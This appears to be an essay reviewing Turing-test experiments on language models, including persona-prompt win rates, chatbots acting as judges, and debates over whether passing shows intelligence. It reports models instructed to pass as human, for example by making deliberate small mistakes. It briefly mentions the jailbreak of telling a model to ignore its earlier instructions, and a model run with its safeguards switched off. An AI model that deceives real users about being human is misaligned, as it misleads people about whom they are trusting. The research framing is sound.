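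The format probably explains part of the gap, because an interrogator with two witnesses can compare the machine's replies with a person's. But the experiments also used different models, instructions and time limits, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the second witness.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen preregistered three experiments using the three-party test, publicly recording their hypotheses in advance. For the first, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit. They then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 21 for the students and 39 for the Prolific participants.

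Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and wrote the first message in each. Messages could be at most 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After five minutes, or earlier if they wished, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. They did not find out whether they were right. The median conversation was eight messages long, so a typical interrogator sent each witness only about four.

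Three language models took part. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, and Meta had made LLaMa-3.1-405B. ELIZA was the deliberately weak control. Each interrogator met four machines, one drawn at random from each of these groups:

- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt
- LLaMa with a persona prompt
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa without a persona
- GPT-4o without a persona, or ELIZA

After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate.

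| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

By Jones and Bergen's standard, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's is. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed with the persona prompt. GPT-4.5's win rate was also significantly above 50% in both groups, so its pass does not depend on a failure to detect a difference. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker because it won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%.

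ELIZA's 23% win rate looks high for a program from the 1960s. If all of those wins came from guesses, interrogators guessed in 46% of games. Guessing at that rate could not explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because guesses pull a win rate towards 50%. In the other games, interrogators would have had to choose GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time.

People probably guessed less often than that. Many of those who picked ELIZA as the human gave a reason, such as that the witness was sarcastic or that an AI would not be so rude. They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA did not fit that expectation. GPT-4o without a persona did, which may be why it did no better than ELIZA despite being far more capable.

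### Instructions worth 37 percentage points

GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with a persona prompt and 36% without it, although its weights were the same in both cases. The prompt told the model to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which this prompt did best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

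The highest-scoring of several candidates usually looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by retesting the chosen prompt in new games.

The short prompt without a persona told the models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received the players' instructions, details of the interface and recent news. Jones and Bergen infer that even very capable models could not easily work out for themselves what kind of behaviour would seem human.

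Someone might object that the credit for passing belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs programming or instructions of some kind, and that a model without any prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. These are good reasons to count the result as a pass, but it is a pass for GPT-4.5 with a particular set of instructions, and another prompt might have given a different result.

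### Fifteen minutes

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with a fifteen-minute limit and 205 new participants from Prolific. Each played two rounds as interrogator and two as witness, for 396 games in total. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was less impressive than GPT-4.5's because it was only marginally significant.

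In the shorter games, interrogators who talked for longer were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA, probably because interrogators could end a game early and those who recognised ELIZA at once did so. In the third experiment, nobody could stop before fifteen minutes had passed. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before, and interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

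Comparing online workers in the short and long games suggests that extra time may still help interrogators a little. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could easily be due to chance, and the participants were different people in each, but both drops are in the direction Edmonds and Gershenson would expect. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which would also show how well a model could keep up a deception over time.

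### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted. They sorted the interrogators' strategies into categories, and a game could belong to several:

| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk, such as daily activities or the witness's job | 61% |
| Opinions, emotions, humour and experiences | 50% |
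| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Knowledge and reasoning, including current events | 12% |

The most popular topics were not the most useful. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily write similar ones.

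Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. A common jailbreak is to tell the model to ignore everything it was told before. A person would probably react with confusion or a joke. But few interrogators tried either approach, and those who did may have been better at the game. Experimenters could test this by randomly assigning some interrogators to use these strategies.

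Interrogators' explanations for their verdicts also had little to do with reasoning. They mentioned the witness's writing style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation, such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions, in 23%. Others said they could "just tell". Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or something the witness did not know. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because that witness did not know a fact that any AI should know. A machine in Turing's game had to hide its skill at arithmetic, and a language model also has to hide how much it knows.

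### Students, Finns and a familiar person

All six machines did worse against students than against online workers. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online workers were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo. The choice of questions explains only part of the difference, because students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies.

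Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more in common with one another than online workers did, and could ask about things a fellow student would know, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. This is plausible, but two other explanations are hard to rule out. The students may have paid more attention, since ELIZA also did worse against them and recognising ELIZA doesn't require knowledge of the campus. The human witnesses were students too, and they may have been easier to recognise as human than the online workers were.

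No trait that Jones and Bergen measured in their exit survey predicted accuracy among both the students and the online workers. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but the online workers' opinions of their own accuracy did not predict how accurate they were.

Researchers in Finland tested whether a less widely spoken language and a smaller culture would make it harder for a language model to imitate a person. They preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges did not. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges could not decide.

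The Finnish model met the preregistered criterion for passing, but 33 definite verdicts are too few to show that judges had no ability to detect it. Their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Judges were undecided in 24% of all the assessments they recorded during the games but in only 8% of the final ones. Their definite verdicts were right about half the time in both cases, so further conversation made them more willing to decide but not noticeably more accurate.

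Passing as a particular person should be harder than just passing as a human. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI system imitated one man. In seven of ten rounds, it seemed more like him than a human friend who was also imitating him. When it competed against the man himself, interrogators chose it in seven of twenty rounds (35%). That is well below the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved against strangers, but with so few rounds the interrogators' success could be luck.

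### More human than the humans

GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare a witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave, not with humanity directly. A machine can match their idea of a person and avoid their idea of an AI better than a real person who is just being themselves. If these expectations change, the win rate may change quickly.

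Jones and Bergen suggest, as one interpretation of their results, that the Turing test is "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test ...". They think the relation between the two has changed since 1950, when a machine would have given itself away mainly by its lack of intelligence. Computers are now so good at sums and chess that these no longer help to identify a person, so interrogators look for personality and manner instead. Intelligence may still be necessary to seem human, but it is not enough, since GPT-4.5 lost most of its games when it played without a persona.

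Jones and Bergen doubt that slang and casual typing can explain why machines passed. They argue that a machine in a three-party test must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, so superficial tricks might make it fail but could not by themselves make it pass. This conclusion is too strong, because if most of the human witnesses wrote careful sentences, a single trick of style might be enough to beat most of them.

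They also mention that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test. If people with the persona prompt beat GPT-4.5, much of its lead over ordinary witnesses must have come from the role.

### Judges who only read

*Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports a much larger study, with 72,191 trials and 1,916 human judges. The researchers first collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems. Most of the judges could not question anyone. In each trial, a judge saw a finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

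Three of the six tasks tested language and three tested vision. In the language tasks, people and machines wrote captions for pictures, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. In two of the vision tasks, they named the main colour in a picture or three things in it. In the third, a device tracked people's eyes as they looked at a picture, and machines predicted where a person would look.

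Zhang and colleagues measured how often judges recognised human answers as human and machine answers as machine-made, and averaged the two rates. Guessing would give a score of 50%. They also trained simple computer programs to make the same judgements.

| Task | Human judges | Trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 57% | 78% |
| Word associations | 53% | higher than people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
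| Main colour | 58% | lower than people |
| Three objects | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

Judges were only slightly better than chance at every task. Word associations were the hardest to judge, unsurprisingly, since judges had only a single word to go on. Judges recognised the human answers 58% of the time and the machines' answers 47% of the time.

To find better judges, Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen had found that knowledge of language models did not help, but their participants were ordinary people rating their own knowledge. Few of them can have been experts, which may explain the different result. Other judges were slightly more accurate after practice with feedback, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

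In conversations, judges took Blenderbot, an older chatbot, for a human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, but took people talking to other people for humans only 64% of the time. Yet the trained classifier detected Blenderbot more easily than any other model. Blenderbot's sentences evidently contained regular patterns that the classifier could use and people overlooked.

The weak correlation between imitation and ordinary performance comes mainly from the captions. A model called GIT had a better standard score than one called BLIP. BLIP was better at passing for human, even though standard scores measure how closely a machine's caption matches what people wrote about the same picture. An accurate caption can leave out whatever a person would have found striking about the picture.

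Mitropolsky and colleagues found that imitation and benchmark results matched very closely across their nine language models. This finding and the one about captioning systems can both be right. The language models ranged from very small to the best available, so the strong ones were better at nearly everything. The captioning systems were all competent at one narrow job, which left more room for differences in style.

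### When judges can ask

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller, live version in which a judge used a phone app to question one person and one machine. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo as the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass for machines. GPT-3.5-Turbo often revealed its identity by replying that it was an AI program and could not discuss politics. The speed and length of its replies may also have helped the judges, although the experimenters tried to disguise them.

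Zhang and colleagues then tested LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, in 188 trials with 28 judges. The judges now made mistakes, though they became more accurate as the conversations got longer, up to a limit of eight exchanges. Much of the judges' earlier perfect score must therefore have come from the particular model and its refusals.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave people transcripts of earlier Turing Tests, and these readers judged about as well as the original interrogators. Asking the questions oneself may therefore be less of an advantage than it seems. The transcripts already contained questions meant to expose a machine, which gave readers much more evidence than the conversations in Zhang and colleagues' study. Most of those were ordinary chats about films or sport, in which neither side was trying to find out what the other was.

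### Machines as judges

Trained programs can beat people at spotting machines, but large language models did poorly at this task in a study from Paris Cité University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026), a German news report on the study, describes how seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each put up to ten questions to a hidden witness. The witness was either one of 20 members of the research group or another language model.

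The chatbots recognised a machine in only three tests. Müller reports this as three out of 238, but that total must include the tests with human witnesses. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, counts three out of 98. The two totals are consistent if each of the seven chatbots questioned all 20 people (140 tests) and seven models under two sets of instructions (98 tests). In that case, the detection rate was about 3%.

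All three successes came against models with minimal instructions to hide that they were AI and write like a person. The chatbots detected these models in three of 49 cases (6.1%). They never detected the other models, which had detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied replies, and make occasional small mistakes.

The chatbot judges called almost everyone human. They were not guessing at random, which would have caught about half of the machines. On average, they gave real people a 78% probability of being human and the machines 88%. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had also found GPT-4.5 more human than the people.

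Other studies have also found chatbots to be poor judges:

- Rathi and colleagues found that language models did significantly worse than people when both read the same kind of transcript.
- In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, nine existing AI models were right 45% of the time on average and people 73%. The best of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several labelled most conversations as human, while one had the opposite bias.
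- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and a number of language models held timed group discussions and then each tried to say who was human. The models did consistently worse than the people.

The people in the Turing Hotel were not especially good at telling humans from machines either. They recognised about 66% of the other humans, but half of the participants they labelled as human were machines. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which should have been a useful clue, but the models also wrote some short messages that looked much like a person's.

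The trained programs in Zhang and colleagues' study had an advantage over these chatbots. The caption program learned from nearly 10,000 examples with correct answers, and most of its test questions came from systems whose work it had already seen. When Zhang and colleagues gave the programs only as many examples as human judges had received for practice, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. A program judging conversations by a model missing from its training did slightly worse than people.

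They also tested ChatGPT as a judge of conversations, without any training. It did poorly at first, but after one example with the correct labels, it identified 59% of the human speakers and 56% of the machines, about as well as the human judges did. A language model that fails as a judge may therefore be able to detect the differences between humans and machines but lack information about which ones matter, just as the models without a persona lacked information about which ones to hide.

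The Paris chatbots also chose their questions poorly, asking mainly about feelings, memories and behaviour. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had little success with similar questions. The chatbots usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the witness's personality seemed or how believable its emotions were. On the few occasions when they correctly identified a machine, the main clue was that its answers were too neatly structured and too similar to one another.

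## Whether the test is still valid for machines trained on human writing

For most of the test's history, a pass would have been hard to explain without intelligence. Critics could describe unintelligent machines that would pass, such as Block's table, but nobody could build them. Language models change this because developers train them to predict what people write, and a model may sound like a person for that reason alone. If so, a pass by a language model is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing could have expected in 1950.

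### The training argument

Bayes's rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, makes the argument precise:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intelligent) ÷ P(pass | not intelligent).

The last two terms are the shares of intelligent and unintelligent machines that would pass. The figures in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that half of all intelligent machines would pass and that the odds of a machine being intelligent before the test are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%.

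| Unintelligent machines that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | Probability of intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 83% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% |
| 25% | 2 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 | 9% |

If 50% of intelligent machines and 1% of unintelligent ones can pass the test, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by 50, enough to make a doubtful claim of intelligence probable. If training on human text raises the pass rate of unintelligent machines to 25%, a pass only doubles those odds, and the claim remains improbable. Training may also help intelligent machines pass, but even if all of them did, a pass would multiply the odds by only 4.

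The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar argument in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* People can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance. If they learned that many factories were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, although the fruit would look the same. Maudlin argues that we likewise credit other people with intelligence because we have good reason to believe that they produce their words in much the way we do. We know that a language model came about differently, and he considers it proper reasoning, not prejudice, to take this into account. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved.

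On this argument, the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how the machine was made. A pass might still multiply the odds by 50 if the machine had learned to talk from a teacher, like Turing's child machine. The test allows any method of construction, and interrogators cannot see which one was used. Allowing any method was an advantage when no known method made imitation easy, but the test now leaves out information that affects what a pass shows.

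However, nobody has measured the 25%. The argument works only if machines can now imitate humans without being intelligent.

### How cheap the imitation is

Models pick up much of a human manner from their training text, which is the best evidence that this manner is easy to imitate. A model can learn slang, jokes about the weather and typical complaints about work without needing any of them itself. French's associations between words turned out to be learnable from text too. Interrogators relied heavily on style, so a machine that learns its style from human writing starts with an advantage that no hand-written program had.

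But training on human writing alone was not enough. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 lost most of its games until Jones and Bergen gave it a persona. Small models also learn from human writing, but they imitated people poorly in experiments by Mitropolsky and colleagues. This suggests that successful imitation needs some further ability, though it might be a narrow one.

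In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied how human-likeness changes as models improve. They used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. Interrogators saw one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. Half had to pick the person's answer and half the model's. Each of the 3,824 participants made one judgement, and the GPT models judged the same pairs.

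Zhao and colleagues measured how well interrogators told the answers apart with a standard statistic,

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

A hit means saying "first" when the first answer is the right choice, and a false alarm means saying "first" when it is not. The function *z* converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate to positions on the normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 matches guessing, and a negative value means choosing wrongly more often than guessing would.

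| Interrogator and task | GPT-4 and human answers | GPT-5 and human answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the model's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People picking the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model picking the model's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model picking the person's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 much harder to recognise as a machine than GPT-4, although nobody had told either model to imitate a person. Zhao and colleagues think GPT-5's closer resemblance to a person was probably a by-product of general improvement. If they are right, the ability to imitate people is less separate from other abilities than the training argument suggests.

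The study supports this less strongly than it first appears to. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly by their length, and GPT-5's were no longer unusually long, which may only reflect a change in OpenAI's preferred style. Zhao and colleagues also used only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story. This was sensible, because it stopped interrogators from spotting mistakes, but it means the results cannot show whether better reasoning made the answers more human.

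*Cultural Competence in Context* reports that in earlier experiments, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had difficulty passing as members of the Finnish majority. Intelligence and long experience of the culture evidently did not make imitation easy for them. A model that imitates well has learned something difficult, even if what it has learned is not general intelligence.

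The premise is therefore more convincing for manner than for the rest of a conversation. Training makes it easy for a machine to write like a shy teenager, but it is much less clear that an unintelligent machine could also deal with hours of searching questions. Even if 25% of unintelligent machines could get through a chat, perhaps only 1% could get through the longer test. If half of the intelligent machines passed that test, passing it would still multiply the odds that a machine is intelligent by 50.

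### Gullible judges

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Gary Marcus calls the test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". He thinks ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5 with its persona all use the same method, benefiting from people's tendency to see intelligence in human mannerisms. He also thinks Goostman's victory contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

Without a persona, GPT-4o lost to ELIZA by only two percentage points and GPT-4.5 did better than ELIZA, so his point that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA is weaker than it sounds. Gullibility alone also cannot explain GPT-4.5's success, since the same interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine.

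Still, there is good evidence that people miss many of the differences between human and machine writing. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a model. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a simple statistical program that used features such as punctuation, typing errors and length distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. Most people did not make good use of these differences and kept treating long answers as a sign of AI, as if they were still judging GPT-4.

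This supports Marcus's low opinion of the judges more than his conclusion about the machine. An interrogator who learned to count commas would identify GPT-5 more often, but dense punctuation is weak evidence of low intelligence. Better judges make the test better at detecting machines, but they make it better at measuring intelligence only if they look for evidence of intelligence.

Marcus repeated his criticism in October 2025 at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports general agreement there that the test had become an unhelpful distraction. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, since people are so easy to fool. The philosopher Peter Millican thought ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing this. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal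 computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that it should be fairly short for Turing's.

Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, objected for a different reason. She called language models "just sequence prediction machines" and said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Better judges might address Hall and Millican's objections but not Dillon's, because she objects to the kind of machine that passes.

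### A test that lasts for hours

According to Marcus, the researcher Toby Ord soon pointed out that details in Jones and Bergen's 2025 paper made its result less convincing than it seemed. Marcus adds that a machine that fools many people for a short time might not fool "a trained judge for hours". This complaint is reasonable, since a typical interrogator in the test sent each witness about four messages. The later fifteen-minute experiment partly addresses this complaint, but its interrogators were not trained either.

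The study by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to expect practice to help. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, and they paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors. They had no clear advantage when asked to pick the person's answer.

A much stricter test has existed on paper since 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing Test by the end of 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

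1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human witnesses. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a place on the committee or name somebody to take it.
2. Each judge interviews the machine and the three people by text for two hours each. This makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial.
3. Each judge says whether each witness is human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.
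4. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
5. Its median rank must also be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

All the witnesses may invent a life story. The human witnesses cannot use any machine enhancement of their intelligence, including an external computer, so they cannot ask a chatbot for help. The rules do not require the judges to be experts, but Kapor's side has a say in choosing them.

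Two hours with each witness is eight times as long as the longest of Jones and Bergen's conversations. The weakness is the number of judges. Suppose that each judge independently has a 60% chance of recognising the machine. The chance that at least two of the three are fooled is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

A machine that judges usually recognise would therefore meet the fourth rule in about a third of trials. The ranking and the requirement of at least three trials per session make a lucky pass less likely, though the rules are unclear about how many trials the machine has to pass. A convincing experiment would use interviews as long as these and many more judges.

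The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not claim victory after Goostman's success in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The site's median forecast for when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test is May 2029. Most of these forecasters therefore seem to think that machines have not yet met such a standard but soon will.

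A win for Kurzweil would show that the success of language models does not depend on short conversations or careless judges. It would not persuade everyone that the machine was intelligent, because Maudlin's objection is about how a machine produces its replies and applies to a two-hour conversation as much as to a short one.

### Six criticisms and Gonçalves's answers

A conference in Cambridge also marked the anniversary in October 2025. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports that the experts there considered the original test outdated and limiting. James Manyika of Google summed up the common view by asking, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" Gonçalves was one of the few who defended it. He answers six criticisms of the test and blames most of them on Weizenbaum, whose ELIZA program shifted the question from whether machines could learn to how easily people can be fooled.

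One objection is that the test encourages deception. Gonçalves replies that Turing wanted human fallibility to come from learning, without special coaching. In a 1951 lecture, Turing warned against choosing a machine's experiences to force it into a structure its makers had planned. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody built it specifically to pass the test.

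That goes further than the evidence. Turing also wrote in 1950 that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in 1952 he allowed it all sorts of tricks. But the lecture suggests how he might have viewed language models. Their training looks fair because their developers did not plan the structure it produced, though the persona prompt looks more like coaching.

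Hall complained at the Royal Society that Turing overestimated people. Gonçalves replies that Turing's 1948 remarks on chess and on intelligence as an "emotional concept" show that he knew how readily people see minds in machines. He thinks Turing still chose ordinary interrogators partly because experts, who can explain how the machine works, have the opposite bias. Gonçalves adds that if a machine passed with ordinary people, this would mark a change in how society sees machines. This defends Turing's foresight well, but it does not show that an ordinary interrogator's verdict is correct.

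Gonçalves rejects the claim that the test is a poor benchmark. He says that critics such as Hayes and Ford judge a thought experiment as if it were a practical one, and he calls the test "a crucial conceptual and historical benchmark" for understanding how AI has developed. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky used Turing's idea to define the aim of their field and never considered holding practical tests. Minsky urged Hugh Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". But according to CHIA, researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

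**One objection is that Turing's paper is unserious or contradicts itself.** Turing called the question whether machines can think meaningless, then spent the longest section of his paper on objections to thinking machines. Gonçalves sees no contradiction, because Turing answered the objections by asking what a machine could do in the imitation game. He also reads the paper's jokes as deliberate irony, in the tradition of the philosopher David Hume. Dillon told the Royal Society meeting that, according to Turing's student Robin Gandy, Turing wrote the paper quickly, enjoyed reading parts of it aloud and thought of it as propaganda. Both accounts could be true, since Turing could have enjoyed writing propaganda and still argued carefully.

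**Imitation is a harmful goal.** The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns of a "Turing trap", in which machines that replace workers leave those workers with less bargaining power. He prefers machines that add to what people can do. Gonçalves replies that this distinction is vague, because a nineteenth-century knitting frame helped the worker who operated it and put others out of work. He blames the way society distributes the profits of automation, not Turing. But even if he is right about the cause, developers could do less harm by aiming at something other than replacement.

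Gonçalves rejects the objection that a machine passing the test teaches us nothing about AI, and says it has taught us two things. Models improve in characteristic ways once their data and computing power exceed certain thresholds, roughly as Turing had guessed. They can also master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He then asks who would have claimed, before machines did it, that learning and using language required no intelligence.

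The best reply to the training argument is to ask whether people have changed their idea of intelligence because machines can now pass the test. Gonçalves describes an "AI effect", in which people think a task needs intelligence until a machine can do it and then decide that it never did. In a 2024 *Science* essay on the Turing Test, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the related point that people's idea of intelligence has changed along with the machines they compare themselves with.

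People can have good reasons to change their minds, though. Before Deep Blue, someone might reasonably have believed that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him but could do nothing else, which was new evidence that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. Such a change of mind is suspicious only if critics would have made it whatever the machine was like. Language models are a less clear case than Deep Blue because they can do far more than converse.

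One way to guard against the AI effect is to say in advance what would count as intelligence. In 2014 Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which a machine would have to answer questions about material it had not seen before. His current example is following four seasons of the TV drama *Succession* and explaining who is lying to whom, and why. In April 2025 he was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to a person. He estimated that a proper version would cost $25 million to $50 million, partly because the questions would have to stay ahead of online reviews, and nobody had fully carried it out.

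### Reacting to a machine and replacing a person

Rapaport thinks Turing meant the test to show how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, rather than what intelligence is. He compares the interrogator to a judge in a television cooking competition, whose verdict depends partly on the dish and partly on personal taste, such as whether the judge likes blue cheese.

Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and notices nothing odd, while an "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for missing abilities. He says that language models have passed with credulous judges and failed with incredulous ones. This fits the two halves of Turing's prediction that "the use of words and general educated opinion" would change. Many people now speak of machines as thinking, but educated opinion remains divided.

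Rapaport lists 18 abilities that an incredulous judge might look for, including making plans, revising beliefs, remembering earlier conversations and caring about the truth. He wrote in January 2026 that models might already have some of them, and parts of the list do look dated. For example, an agent that completes a freelance project has to make and carry out some kind of plan. Caring about the truth is harder to check, because a model could give accurate answers without caring about anything.

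The list is also slightly at odds with the comparison to cooking. If only the judge's reaction matters, it is unclear why judges should look for these 18 abilities. Rapaport answers that a dish must at least be edible, and some abilities may be necessary in the same way. His answer makes intelligence depend partly on the machine, not only on the judge's reaction.

Rapaport's practical advice does not depend on this. He recommends checking what an AI writes, and checking what people write in the same way. When he once searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary combined two men with the same name and told him that the actor was also a professor of science and technology policy. Anyone who accepts such an answer has acted as a credulous judge, perhaps without realising it.

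Jones and Bergen offer another view, that the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anybody noticing. The training argument does not affect this, because an imitation that nobody detects can replace a person in a conversation however it was produced. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Bergen mentions bots that might persuade people to give away their social security numbers or vote for a particular party.

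The test is a valid but narrow measure of whether a machine can substitute for a person. GPT-4.5 was able to take the place of a stranger in a short chat, but this does not show that it could replace a colleague or a close friend, whom people know well and expect things from. The same machine may also succeed in one group and fail in another. As *Cultural Competence in Context* puts it, results "are not properties of models alone". To test a particular kind of substitution, experimenters have to choose interrogators and conversations that resemble it.

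In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Samuel Gerald Collins (2026; not the sociologist Harry Collins) uses the test to describe everyday life and leaves aside the question of machine intelligence. People now have to judge whether an essay, a song or a dating profile came from a machine. Collins arranges such cases in a grid by whether they seem authentic and whether they involve deception. A fan who discovers that a favourite band is a machine has been deceived, but a podcaster who uses twenty seconds of machine-made music as an introduction has deceived nobody, and listeners may care only whether the music sounds good enough.

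Collins analysed more than 15,000 posts and comments about AI from three Reddit forums, on work, university teaching and dating. Teachers described students who handed in machine-written assignments, which Collins places among the inauthentic and deceptive cases. Workers complained of having to correct AI-written code that did not work, though nobody had deceived them. The positions on the grid are Collins's own judgements, and people who post about AI on these forums are not typical of people in general. Even so, Collins identifies a burden that laboratory experiments miss. A student whose honest essay resembles a chatbot's has to prove that a person wrote it, with a grade at stake, whereas the human witness in Turing's game only has to help the interrogator.

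### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in the journal *Nature* that the answer is yes. One of the four is the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing Test experiments. They do not rest their case on a pass. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, they consider three levels of evidence:

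- The "Turing-test" level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires such things as gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of any individual person. They also argue that we judge other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

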